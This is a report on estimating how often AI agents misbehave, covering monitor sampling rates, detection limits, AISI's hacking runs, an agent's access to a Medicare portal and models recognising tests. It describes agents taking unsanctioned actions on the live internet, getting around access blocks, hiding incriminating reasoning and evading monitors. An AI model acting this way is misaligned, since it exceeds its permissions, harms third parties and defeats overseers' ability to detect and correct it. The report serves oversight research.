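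Even two rates "per task" may not be comparable, because tasks differ in length. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, whereas a task in one of OpenAI's simulations was a single turn by the model. If each turn had an independent 0.063% chance of a serious violation, a job of 100 turns would have about a 6% chance of at least one such violation.

### How much activity the monitors check

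Checking every action with a second AI model is expensive, so companies often check a sample. A summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report by rud.is (2026) gives these shares for the company's internal traffic:

| Type of traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
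| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

People review about 50 of the resulting cases a week. If the monitor checks 0.2% of actions, it has at most a 0.2% chance of detecting a single harmful action, so the upper bound that a clean record puts on the rate of harmful actions is at least 500 times as high as with perfect detection. Repeated misbehaviour is easier to catch. If an agent takes 20 harmful actions and the monitor samples each independently, the chance that it checks at least one is 99.7% at a 25% sampling rate, but only 4% at 0.2%.

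These shares may already be out of date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It had previously reviewed most evaluations only by sampling, and only afterwards, and the break-ins happened during evaluations.

OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, both inside the company and among customers. The system card lists some limits of this monitoring. For certain customer requests, the monitor can't link separate steps into one sequence. It runs while the agent acts, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It can also miss the harm in an action it checks.

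There is little published evidence on how often monitors recognize harmful actions. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that one product's filter for dangerous actions would have blocked two of them. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval for the filter's detection rate is 9% to 99%. Anthropic's new blocking monitors caught the behaviour "reliably", but they were built after the incidents, so their success on those cases is weak evidence of how well they would detect different ones. OpenAI replayed a small set of past failures with new safeguards and reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" and missed only low-severity actions, but it does not give a detection rate.

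Anthropic's large search may also have missed incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed only those. The search found all four known incidents again, but that result is consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that they came from a hacking exercise it had run 122 times with seven AI models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

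Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. AISI counted the affected runs by reviewing the full set with automated scans and expert analysis, so the 10 does not depend only on the original alarm. The total conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
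| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

All these intervals assume that the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained line of activity by one agent. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than 4% to 15%.

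The 8% also does not measure how often customers' agents misbehave. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet. The exercise was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules.

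Conditions like these can greatly change the rate. The system card reports a later AISI test in which GPT-6 Astra attempted similar exercises in a fully simulated environment. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

To estimate how often agents fail in deployment, an analyst would need to know how often customers set tasks like these and how often agents fail on them with the normal safeguards on. If one customer task in 10,000 resembled AISI's exercise and agents failed on 8% of those, they would contribute 8 failures per million customer tasks. The safeguards would probably reduce that number, but the test doesn't measure failures on all other tasks, so the total could be higher or lower than 8 per million. AISI says it cannot yet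 tell how likely the behaviour is outside testing.

### The Medicare files and the effect of late discovery

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent was blocked from some information on the portal and found a way around the block. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

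OpenAI found the incident through a review of its models' behaviour, which it had started after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The Geek's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*, a report on a Russian technology site, dates the discovery to August. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, 84 days after the access. The public learned of the incident two weeks later.

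An analyst counting break-ins to government websites at the end of July would have missed this one. OpenAI could have added it to the June count in August, and the Australian government only in September. Comparing the company's list with the government's in July would not have revealed it, because the government's systems had also failed to detect the access.

An analyst can correct for late discovery if earlier incidents show how long discovery usually takes. Suppose a company's agents do the same amount of work each month, and the company counts its known incidents on 31 July:

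| Month of incident | Known on 31 July | Share usually discovered by then | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| May | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| June | 2 | 20% | 10 |

The estimated total hasn't changed, even though the known incidents fall from eight to two. If the company knew of no incidents in June, the 95% upper bound for that month would be 3/0.2, or 15 incidents, compared with 3 if it detected every incident.

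The estimated delays are probably too short. AISI detected its agents' behaviour within three days of its start, but Anthropic did not find its fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. A company that had been looking for incidents for three months could not have observed a seven-month delay, so it would overestimate the share of incidents it had already discovered. Incidents that nobody discovers are missing from the estimate.

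Outsiders may find some unauthorized actions that a company misses. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. An analyst could compare a list of such sites with the company's own list to look for missed events, though an agent can use a site without breaking into it.

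### Agents that recognize a test

An AI model may act differently if it recognizes a test. Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and of tests it mistakes for real tasks. If it recognizes half of its tests, it will misbehave in 1% of all tests. If a later version recognizes 95% of them, the measured rate will drop to 0.1%, even though the agent still misbehaves in 2% of real tasks.

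OpenAI tried to make its tests realistic by reusing 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff. It kept the earlier conversation and had each model produce a new final turn, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded the results. It flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times (0.135%). The 95% intervals, 0.043% to 0.088% and 0.106% to 0.169%, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

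GPT-6 Astra may also have had fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol because it recognized the test. Its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This is useful evidence, but it can't account for tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing that down.

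The problem was greater in tests by Apollo Research, an organization that looks for deception by AI models. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Because of this awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how the model would act elsewhere.

The measured rate can also be too high if the model recognizes the test. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can be harmed, the 12% overstates the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. A model's stated belief that it is being tested is therefore not enough reason to discard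 the result.

When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its break-in, the model more readily admitted possible harm if it had been told that no outside observer would see its answers.

### When written reasoning reveals less

A model's written reasoning can help a monitor tell whether the model made an honest mistake or acted deliberately, but the reasoning may be incomplete or inaccurate. In July, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. One type of monitor that reads this reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident.

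OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes succeeded in avoiding detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI says these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that the model was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions. But it also says the findings show the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

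This complicates the comparison of 34 flags with 73, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation from the models' written reasoning. If the monitor detected 80% of serious misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol but only 40% by GPT-6 Astra, the true totals would be about 91 and 85, and nearly all the improvement would disappear. The two models would be equally safe if the monitor's detection rate for Astra were 47% of its rate for Sol. These calculations assume every flag is correct, but a false-alarm rate of only 0.05% would produce about 27 flags, most of Astra's 34.

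OpenAI has not published the monitor's detection rates for those tasks, so an outsider can't tell how much of the reduction is real. Detection of severe misbehaviour may be unlikely to have fallen that far, because OpenAI found that a monitor can often identify highly destructive actions without access to any reasoning. In its tests, a monitor given only the actions did better with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a monitor given everything generally did worse with Astra.

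Other tests can be scored from a model's actions, without reading its reasoning. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a second target that they had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Less informative reasoning can't explain this difference, but GPT-6 Astra recognizing the test still could. OpenAI cautions that GPT-6 Astra's zero rate comes from only two planted services in unusually hard exercises.

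Engineers can use staged misbehaviour to measure the monitor as well. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to commit sabotage in an isolated copy of some company systems, where software independently recorded whether it succeeded. A monitor designed to miss as little as possible, with access to the full record, detected nearly all of the successful sabotage. OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority that alerts the security team. The first monitor's result probably overstates what monitors can achieve in daily use, because its designers accepted many false alarms. Instructed sabotage may also be easier or harder to detect than misbehaviour that arises during ordinary work.
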